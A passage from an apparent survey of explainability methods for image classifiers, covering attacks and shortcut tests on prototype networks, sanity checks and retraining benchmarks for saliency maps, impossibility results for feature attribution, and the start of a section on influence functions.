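The search worked. In one example, the network still names the right species, but the head prototype now matches the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had for the actual head. The stomach doesn't visibly resemble the prototype, but the score sheet for this photograph is still correct about the computation, because the network found a high similarity there and added points for it.

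The team measured how easily this happens by trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five moved. They also tested the standard defence, adversarial training, which adds deliberately harmful noise to the training images.

| Encoder | Usual training: accuracy | Photographs with a moved match | Adversarial training: accuracy | Photographs with a moved match |
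|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 99.5% | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 93.0% | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The defence prevents well over half of the otherwise successful attacks but lowers accuracy by about 20 points, whereas switching from a plain network to ProtoPNet lowered it by at most 3.5 points on cropped bird images. The rates of 93% and 99.5% are for deliberate attacks by someone with full access to the network, and they don't measure how often a head prototype matches a stomach in ordinary photographs.

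### Compression marks as a hidden clue

The other experiment involves no attacker and tests for patches that a person finds similar but the network does not. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves marks that people hardly notice. They trained three ProtoPNets on the mixture of compressed and uncompressed photographs, then tested them on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals.

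| Encoder | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 35.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 36.0 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 31.5 |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the compressed half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use the marks, which rule out half the species. That would also explain why the scores on compressed photographs are higher than the 76% to 80% that the team's ProtoPNets reached after ordinary training.

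The prototypes did not reveal any of this. For a compressed photo, the score sheet showed a sensible match, such as one head beside another. When the team fed in the original version of the same photo, the similarity score dropped sharply and the ranking of the prototypes changed, so the network had not simply scaled all its scores down.

This result matters more in practice than the moved head. Pictures in a training set often come from several sources, with different cameras, scanners or file formats, and one source may supply most of the examples of one class, as a hospital that treats a disease might supply most of the scans that show it. Any classifier can learn to rely on the source as a shortcut. A built-in explanation is supposed to expose this, but here the user would see two similar pictures and have no reason for doubt, whereas a head matched to a stomach looks wrong. Hoffmann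 and colleagues are most worried about medical images, where people are worse at spotting an odd match than in pictures of birds. Their set-up was extreme, though, because the marks separated half the classes perfectly. A weaker link between source and class would presumably distort the scores less.

As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks while compressing each training image with a probability of one half, so that compression marks no longer gave the class away. The top similarity scores became much steadier, though not perfectly steady, and accuracy on the original photographs was 76.3% to 77.7%. They count this as a loss of accuracy, but most of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. Compared with the ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs, the change ranges from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.9. The drawback is that developers can only randomise disturbances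 they have thought of.

### Birds classified by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes rather than the input. They trained ProtoViT on birds in the usual way, then ran photographs from Stanford Cars through its encoder. For each stored prototype, they found the car part with the most similar representation, overwrote the prototype with that representation, and fine-tuned the network's final weights. For comparison, they repeated this with photographs of 13 bird species not in the CUB dataset.

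| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, the network loses only 1.5 points, and car parts work as well as parts of unfamiliar birds when used as prototypes. Some explanations are absurd. The strongest evidence that one bird is a least auklet is the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scores 3.23 out of 4. Others show what the encoder may be responding to, such as color when blue birds match blue bodywork.

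These score sheets are accurate, unlike a woodpecker's score sheet with pictures of ducks pasted over it. The stored numbers are the representations of car parts, and the network does compare the bird with them. A displayed example can therefore be exactly what the network used and still not give a person any recognisable reason for the answer.

One likely explanation is that prototypes work as landmarks. A walker who knows his distance to enough landmarks can work out where he is, whatever the landmarks are. Similarly, an input's similarities to 2,000 stored vectors probably provide enough information about its representation for the final layer to identify the species, regardless of what the vectors depict.

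Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it required deliberate tampering. In normal training, ProtoViT takes each prototype from photographs of the right species, and the encoder learns to represent the input and prototype similarly. The experiment does show that high accuracy and a genuine stored example are not evidence of a meaningful resemblance. The problem is obvious when the prototype is a headlight, but would be hard to notice if it were a bird's wing that matched for an equally poor reason.

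PIP-Net stores no prototypes to swap, but Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who controls training can plant a trigger that changes the network's answer without appearing in its explanation. They also failed to reproduce PIP-Net's ability to abstain. Their versions, trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, never declined to answer and accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar, compared with the 12.9% that Nauta and colleagues had reported.

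### Which part of the photograph produced the score

In all these networks, the user also relies on a box that marks the matching part of the photograph. ProtoPNet draws the box from its enlarged similarity map, but each cell of that map can depend on the entire photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, note that ProtoPNet's code calculates the area each cell depends on but never uses the result.

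The researchers tested the boxes by deleting pixels. If a method ranks pixels correctly, removing the ones it ranks highest should greatly reduce the similarity score. They removed up to 2% of each image and compared the enlarged map with two methods that trace the score back through the encoder. SmoothGrads averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over many noisy copies of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) passes the score back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs to each layer. Both methods picked out more faithful patches than the enlarged map.

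Imprecise boxes can make a network look worse than it is. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a later version of the study, examined ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of its prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs seemed to show background. With PRP, only 0.5% did. A user might think the network was comparing only branches when the bird also affected the comparison. The gap was smaller for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, which contain less background. Imprecise boxes can also hide flaws, and Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which they hid ProtoPNet's dependence on artefacts such as watermarks.

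This repair weakens the contrast between built-in and post hoc explanations, because SmoothGrads and PRP are post hoc feature attribution methods. In the woodpecker example, the 7.669 points for the head prototype are part of the computation, but the claim that they came from the head is an estimate, and improving that estimate requires the kind of saliency map that prototype networks were meant to replace.

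Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, introduced a standard test for spatial misalignment, which Janusz and colleagues still used in 2026. The test changes only pixels outside the highlighted region, choosing the changes to do as much damage as possible. It then measures how far the region moves, how much the prototype's similarity score falls, and how many prototypes of other classes overtake it. If the region contained everything that mattered, all three measures would be zero. The paper also proposes a way to compensate for the misalignment in existing networks, and reports that it works.

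### Consistency and stability scores

A prototype that represents a bird's head should match the head in every photograph, and adding a little noise to a photograph should not change where the prototype matches. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) measures both properties using the CUB dataset, in which people have marked the position of the beak, crown, wings and other parts in every photograph.

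For prototype j and photograph x, the program draws a box of fixed size around the point of highest similarity and lists the marked parts inside it. Call this list oⱼ(x). Let aⱼᵢ be the share of test photographs of the prototype's own species in which part i falls inside the box. With M prototypes and a threshold μ, the consistency score is the share of prototypes that find some part often enough:

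$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_i a_{ji} \ge \mu\Big] .$$

The stability score is the share of photographs in which the list stays the same after noise ξ, averaged over prototypes:

$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|I_j|} \sum_{x \in I_j} \mathbf{1}\big[o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\big] ,$$

where Iⱼ is the set of test photographs of that species. Suppose the threshold is 80% and a species has 30 test photographs. A prototype whose box contains the crown in 25 of them is consistent. One that finds the crown in 15 and a wing in the other 15 is not.

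Carretero and colleagues collected scores for seven networks in 2026, using random noise for stability. The accuracy column comes from the same paper.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| ProtoTree | 16.4% | 23.2% | 82.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 35.7% | 58.4% | 85.5% |
| PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
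| OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% | 85.6% |
| LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% | 81.5% |

The consistency score uses ordinary photographs, unlike the stomach and car experiments, so it comes closest to measuring how often resemblance fails in normal use. More than 70% of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail the test, but that doesn't make all their matches misleading. A prototype may fail because it alternates between neighbouring parts such as the crown and forehead, or because the box is in the wrong place, since the program positions it using the same enlarged map that Xu-Darme and colleagues found unreliable. Prototypes that pass can also mislead, because a network that scored heads by their compression marks could still have perfectly consistent head prototypes.

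The four least consistent networks, in the top rows, all use projection. PIP-Net and OPAL, which store no patches, are more consistent. Encoders explain part of the difference, as shown by a related measure called purity, the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that contain its most common part. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lists a purity of 0.84 for PIP-Net with the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder and 0.63 with ResNet-50. The four projecting networks score between 0.13 and 0.44 with ResNet-50, so PIP-Net still leads when the encoder is the same. Tying a prototype to a real photograph evidently doesn't make it represent one recognisable thing.

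Building prototypes into a network from the start doesn't guarantee that they will be more consistent or stable than prototypes added after training. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) splits the last layer of an ordinary trained classifier into prototypes. On four encoders, these prototypes scored 3.8 to 9.4 points higher on consistency and 11 to 23.7 points higher on stability than those of earlier built-in networks.

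Huang and colleagues found that consistency and stability rise with accuracy. The link looks weaker in the table above, where LucidPPN is the most consistent network but only fifth in accuracy. LucidPPN has an advantage in consistency because it trains with the output of a separate model that finds object parts.

Part labels limit what the scores can measure. *FaCT* (2025) objects that few classes have such labels, and that a useful concept need not correspond to any labelled part. A prototype for orange plumage, for example, might match the breast of one bird and the wing of another. The paper instead compares the highlighted regions using DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and subtracts the score of a random concept. This works for any class, but it relies on a second network's measure of similarity to check the first's. *Tell me why* (2025) applies the two scores to FunnyBirds, a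 set of computer-drawn birds whose parts are known exactly. It also measures how much of a prediction the displayed prototypes account for. By that measure, the three comparisons printed for the red-bellied woodpecker explain 52% of its score.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) leave resemblance out of their automatic benchmark in *From Confusion to Clarity*. They treat a prototype explanation as complete by design because it is "equivalent to the model itself", but say that only studies with people can show whether it fits what users know.

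### Milder changes

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, altered images in ways that everyday handling might alter a photograph. They raised brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shifted the hue slightly, and added light noise, a small blur and mild JPEG compression, all at once. The location and strength of PIP-Net's matches changed less than those of ProtoPNet or ProtoPool, as one would expect because PIP-Net is trained on altered pictures.

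ProtoPNet was more sensitive on an easy task with ten kinds of animal than on birds or cars. Schlinge and colleagues infer that it relies on simple features such as colour when those are enough to separate the classes. If so, good scores on birds may not predict good scores on other problems. All three networks had trained on images with similar changes in colour and lighting, so networks without such training might do worse.

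### Repairing the prototypes

Some prototypes show no part of the object. In one example in *Diverse by Design*, ProtoPNet's prototypes include five that show background and two that show the same wing. Chen and colleagues proposed pruning background prototypes after training, but when Schlinge and colleagues tried this on birds, pruning removed only about 108 of 2,000 prototypes. The remaining prototypes covered about as much background as before, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. Changing the training seems to work better. The network in *Diverse by Design* reached 81.69% accuracy when its training also directed prototypes towards the bird, and 81.57% when it didn't.

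Huang and colleagues trace mixed-up prototypes to two causes. The first is that deep layers of an encoder lose information about where things are in the picture, so the team trains them to preserve the spatial pattern of earlier layers. The second is that prototypes are subject to conflicting demands. A chipping sparrow's wing prototype, for example, must match that wing but not the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. The team removes this conflict by letting each prototype count only towards its own species. It reports gains in accuracy, consistency and stability with both changes. *ProtoMask* (2025), which first cuts pictures into regions with a segmentation model, had the lowest consistency of the networks in its own comparison. The segmentation model divided photographs of the same species in different ways, and the prototypes still covered several parts.

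Another approach is to illustrate each prototype with several patches. A user who sees only one patch, showing a red head against green leaves, cannot tell whether colour, shape or background matters. PIP-Net shows ten patches per prototype, and the later ProtoConcepts also shows several. If the ten patches share only the colour red, the user can narrow down the possibilities, and if half show heads and half show wings, the user can easily see that the prototype mixes the two. Extra patches would not have helped in the compression experiment, though, because all ten would have carried the same faint marks.

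Once people can see a mixture, they can correct it. Michalski and colleagues built a system on top of PIP-Net that does this in three steps:

1. The program looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches fall into separate groups.
2. A person sorts the patches into concept A, concept B or something else.
3. The program duplicates the prototype and trains one copy on each concept, leaving the encoder frozen.

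Splitting ten bird prototypes without human sorting raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. Then 54 people did the sorting, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Participants called 92% of the selected bird prototypes inconsistent, which is weak evidence about prototypes in general because the program had picked the ten worst. They judged 88% of the split bird prototypes to be more consistent than before. The work took six to ten minutes on average.

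Participants agreed on how to sort bird patches 89% of the time but pet patches only 50% of the time, possibly because some pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts. On FunnyBirds, accuracy fell as the number of split prototypes grew.

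## Tests of saliency maps and feature attribution

Xu-Darme and colleagues used two feature attribution methods, which score the parts of an input, to find out which part of a photograph a prototype had matched. Designers of prototype networks usually present such methods as inferior to their own. Many feature attribution methods have done badly in tests, though some of the tests have also turned out to be faulty.

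### Five ways to score a feature

Let F(x) be the score that a classifier gives one class, such as "heron", for an input x. The input gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, measures how fast that score changes when feature i changes slightly. It takes little computation, but it is zero for any feature whose effect has levelled off, even if that feature added a lot to the score before then.

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by following a straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the input. The method averages the gradient along the line and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

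$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt .$$

The results add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the class score when only the features in the set S have their real values. The method adds the p features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes when it arrives:

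$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

SHAP, the best-known attribution method based on Shapley values, fills in missing features with values from the training data. Shapley values are also complete, but computing them exactly for p features takes 2ᵖ class scores, so programs estimate them from samples.

LIME makes many altered copies z of the input, for example by hiding patches of an image, and fits a linear model to the scores that the classifier gives them:

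$$\min_{w,\,c}\; \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(F(z) - c - w^{\top} z\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Copies closer to the original get a larger weight π(z), and the coefficient wᵢ is the attribution for feature i. The method uses a small model as a substitute for a large one, which is the kind of explanation Rudin objects to most.

Grad-CAM uses the grid of values at the end of a convolutional encoder instead of the pixels:

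$$M = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \beta_k A^k\Big), \qquad \beta_k = \frac1Z \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{uv}} .$$

Here Aᵏ is the grid for channel k, βₖ is the class score's gradient averaged over the grid's Z cells, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The program then enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the photograph, as ProtoPNet does with its similarity map.

These methods can disagree even when they all work perfectly. Suppose a network gives a photograph 4 points for a heron's neck and 2 for its bill, but caps the total at 4. Its output is then F = min(a + b, 4), with a = 4, b = 2, and a baseline of zero for both.

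| Method | Neck | Bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Drop in score when only that feature is removed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The gradients are zero because the total is well above the cap. On the line from the baseline to the input, the score rises for the first two-thirds of the way and then stays at 4, so integrated gradients credit each feature with two-thirds of its points. For the Shapley values, the neck raises the score by 4 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, an average of 3. The bill raises it by 2 if added first and by nothing if added second, an average of 1. Removing the bill would leave the score at 4, but a user who reads "bill: 1" may conclude that the bill affected the answer.

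### Randomising the network

A saliency map that outlines a bird can look convincing without explaining the classifier, because an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the bird without using any classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the network it is supposed to explain. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. In either test, maps that stay the same can't explain what the network learned.

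Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a small bird was still visible with several blocks of layers randomised, and the maps were still similar by measures that ignore whether a score is positive or negative. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the formula multiplies by the input, which leaves the image visible in the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this effect of the multiplication and found that the conclusions about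 images did not carry over directly to text.

The test soon drew objections. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an early version of the study in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, showing that integrated gradients pass if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may both correctly produce a map of the digit.

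Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. They accept that a map should depend on the model, but worry that a carefully run version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't tell good methods from bad ones.

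Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more basic problem, which is that the randomisation test favours noisy maps because it rewards maps that change. They prove that, under mild conditions, the usual similarity measure is lowest for maps whose pixels are uncorrelated, so a method that outputs random dots would get an excellent score. They also found that guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, clearly beats input gradients and integrated gradients on a test that covers the highlighted regions and measures how far the class score falls. Randomising the top layers can also leave much of the network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet, whose shortcut connections carry signals past each layer, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should stay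 similar too.

The randomisation test is useful for catching methods that behave like edge detectors, provided that the task offers more than one thing to highlight, but it is a poor way to rank methods. It is also fairly easy to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two failing methods to compare gradients across all classes, and both then passed.

### Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining

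If a saliency map has found the important pixels, deleting them should reduce accuracy. But accuracy may also fall because the altered images are unlike any the network has seen. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem by retraining. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. They then trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each altered dataset and measured their accuracy. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs (ImageNet, birds and food).

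The original ImageNet network classified 76.68% of images correctly. With 90% of pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on, not because information was lost.

Deleting the pixels ranked highest by input gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation hurt accuracy less than deleting random pixels, on all three datasets and at every level of deletion. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or Shapley values, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive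 Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10 with both. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. With integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were deleted.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. If either the neck or the bill is enough to identify a heron, a network that relied on the neck can learn to use the bill once the neck is removed. A correct map would then fail the test.

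A later objection concerns the shape of the deleted area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from the CUB bird photographs. Neither uses information about a network. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

| Share of pixels deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
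| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but it can't recover a bird's missing head. The retraining test therefore favours maps with large, smooth blobs. To check this, Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, which cannot add information about the network. One kind of blurring improved the score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. Blurring also improved scores on ROAD, a later version of the test meant to remove such distortions, in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

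Grad-CAM's good results on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to its coarse grid. The 2021 study suggested this explanation, and found that smoothing its own method's maps improved their results to about Grad-CAM's level. This bias doesn't fully explain the gradient methods' poor results, because the random pixels that outperformed them were also scattered.

### Watermarks and manipulated maps

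A main reason to look at a saliency map is to catch a network using a shortcut, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps can do this. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos had a faint watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark could not help predict the class. The third had no watermarks.

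Networks trained on the first version used the shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, fell from 92 to 79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. But the maps differed little between these networks and the others. On a watermarked photograph, the marked area got about twice the average importance whichever version the network had trained on. Across five methods, including integrated gradients and a variant of SHAP, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue, or had seen it equally on both classes, explained 2% or 3%.

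Part of the similarity could be legitimate, since a network trained on the second version may use the watermark to infer what lies beneath it. When Clark and colleagues stored the same images with dark pixels as high numbers instead of low ones, accuracy stayed about the same, but the watermark's importance went from above average to below average for some methods, which is harder to defend. The five methods tested did not include Grad-CAM or LIME. Prototypes had failed a similar test, when ProtoPNet matched heads to heads while relying on compression marks. Saliency maps at least highlight the watermark, but they do so even for networks that have never learned to use it.

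People can also change saliency maps on purpose. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites two papers in which imperceptible changes to images altered their saliency maps, and Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier attacks. The capped heron score shows how this can happen. If the neck and bill add up to 3.99, the score is 3.99 and both gradients are 1. If they add up to 4.01, the score is 4 and both gradients are 0, so the explanation changes completely while the score rises by only 0.01. Large networks contain huge numbers of such kinks, and an attacker can search for pixel changes that cross many of them at once. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same kind of search to move a prototype's match from a bird's head to its stomach, so storing training examples does not prevent these attacks.

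### Limits on complete and linear methods

Integrated gradients and SHAP have another weakness that better computation cannot remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

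An attribution that satisfies completeness can fail to show how a model responds to small changes in a feature. If the model has only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to equal F(x) − F(x′), regardless of the scores between the baseline x′ and the input x. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, one model's score might rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises to 2 at the halfway point, falls back to 1 at the input and keeps falling beyond it. Both models give the feature an attribution of 1, but raising the feature slightly above the input raises the first model's score and lowers the second's. If the second model scored loan applicants on income, an applicant advised to earn a little more because of the positive attribution would be badly misled.

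The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether a model behaves in one way near the input or in another, such as rising or falling. Let Spec be the probability of recognising the first behaviour and Sens the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1 ,$$

which a coin toss already achieves. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. Its designer only has to adjust the model's output further away, where the baseline lies. This also means that someone who controls a model could, in principle, give a sensitive feature such as race any attribution they liked without changing how the model responds to it near that input.

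The theorem requires models that can represent piecewise linear functions, as neural networks can, and a baseline that extends beyond the region of interest. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work well. Since it concerns the worst case, ordinary training might still produce models on which the methods succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could identify the direction in which to change a feature, and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The image result has limited practical relevance because each feature was a single pixel, and people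 rarely use saliency maps to study individual pixels.

They suggest deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, a program can vary those pixels and record the output. If the models are sufficiently smooth, about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of the models that respond, with no false alarms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If bill length and neck length carry the same information, one well-trained model may rely on the bill and another on the neck, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features individually can fail even on very simple functions with one correlated group, but that scoring groups of features can succeed.

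### Benchmarks from 2026

Recent benchmarks suggest that the best attribution method still depends heavily on the network. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight image networks, using 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods by how often a map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object, and the average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35. Grad-CAM hit the box 98% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 55% of the time on EfficientViT-B2, a newer transformer, which is below the 61% expected from a random pixel.

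Even the high scores depend heavily on the size of the boxes. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of a map's total lay on the object, no method exceeded 60% on any network, compared with 18% for a random map. These tests measure location rather than faithfulness. A map that highlights the water behind a heron would score poorly, but it may be correct if the network uses the water. One of the benchmark's two measures of faithfulness hardly distinguished between the methods.

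Tests on language models gave similar results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied attribution to 116 features inside a language model, then changed each feature and measured the effect. The importance scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the measured effects at only 0.26 to 0.28, and they did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

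Researchers also disagree about what a faithful attribution should predict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that common criteria rank the same two explanations differently. Sufficiency requires the prediction to hold when only the highlighted features remain, and comprehensiveness requires it to weaken when they are removed. If either a neck or a bill is enough for a network to predict "heron", highlighting only the neck in an image that shows both satisfies sufficiency but not comprehensiveness.

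### Maps and examples on the same terms

A saliency map shows which parts of the input contributed to a score, but it doesn't identify any training data. It could mark the antelope in one of the photographs that Yeh and colleagues studied, but it could not have led them to the four mislabelled training images that caused the errors. ProtoPNet's display includes a training photograph, but it needs its own map to show where the match is.

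*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) scores both kinds of explanation with the same benchmark, using computer-drawn birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and the program can redraw it without any one of them. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image. The benchmark converts every explanation into one importance score per part and compares these scores with how much the class score falls when each part is removed. Hesse and colleagues warn that the conversion can never be completely fair to every type of explanation.

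ProtoPNet originally scored 0.24 for correctness on the FunnyBirds benchmark, where scores run from 0 to 1 and 0.5 means no correlation. The score made it look as if ProtoPNet's explanations ranked the parts backwards. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found two reasons. The benchmark treated every pixel in ProtoPNet's boxes as equally important while using detailed maps for other methods, and its code contained an error. Fixing the error raised the score to 0.75, and using similarity maps instead of boxes raised it to 0.83, a correlation of about 0.66. Three of the four completeness measures fell slightly with the maps, because large boxes cover nearly every part and so rarely miss an important one.

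A prototype display can show fairly accurately which parts of a simple drawn bird mattered, but its accuracy depends on the encoder. In Opłatek and colleagues' own version of the experiment, ProtoPNets with two other encoders classified more birds correctly but scored 0.48 and 0.49, no better than chance. Their maps were inaccurate even though the arithmetic on the score sheets was exact.

Post hoc methods have a large practical advantage because they work on models that already exist. Nishankar and colleagues could explain eight public networks without retraining any of them, whereas a prototype network needs its own training and may lose some accuracy. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, and a few methods fit only certain designs. One built for transformers had suitable rules for just one of the eight networks. But LIME and the simpler method of covering part of the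 image only require running the model and reading its output, so an outsider can use them to examine a company's classifier without seeing its weights or training data.

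## Removal and retraining experiments

Covering the bill in a photo of a heron tests whether a classifier's prediction depends on that part of the input. Testing whether the prediction depends on a training example is harder, because the example had its effect during training. The strict test of counterfactual dependence is leave-one-out retraining, which removes the example and trains the model again. This takes at least one full training run per example, so most researchers try to predict the result instead.

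### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a tool that statisticians had developed for small linear models in the 1970s and 1980s. To estimate the effect of removing an example without removing it, one calculates how the model would respond if the example counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolates from that rate of change to full removal.

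Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters and n the number of training examples. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing z changes the loss on a test input t by approximately

$$\Delta L(t) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(t,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) .$$

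The last term, ∇L(z, θ̂), measures how strongly training on z would still change the parameters. It is largest for examples that the model fits badly, which is also why they get the largest weights in representer points. The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the other examples constrain the parameters, so the parameters move furthest in directions that the rest of the data barely constrain. ∇L(t, θ̂) converts the change in the parameters into a change in the test loss. A positive result means that removing z would make the prediction worse, so z was helpful.

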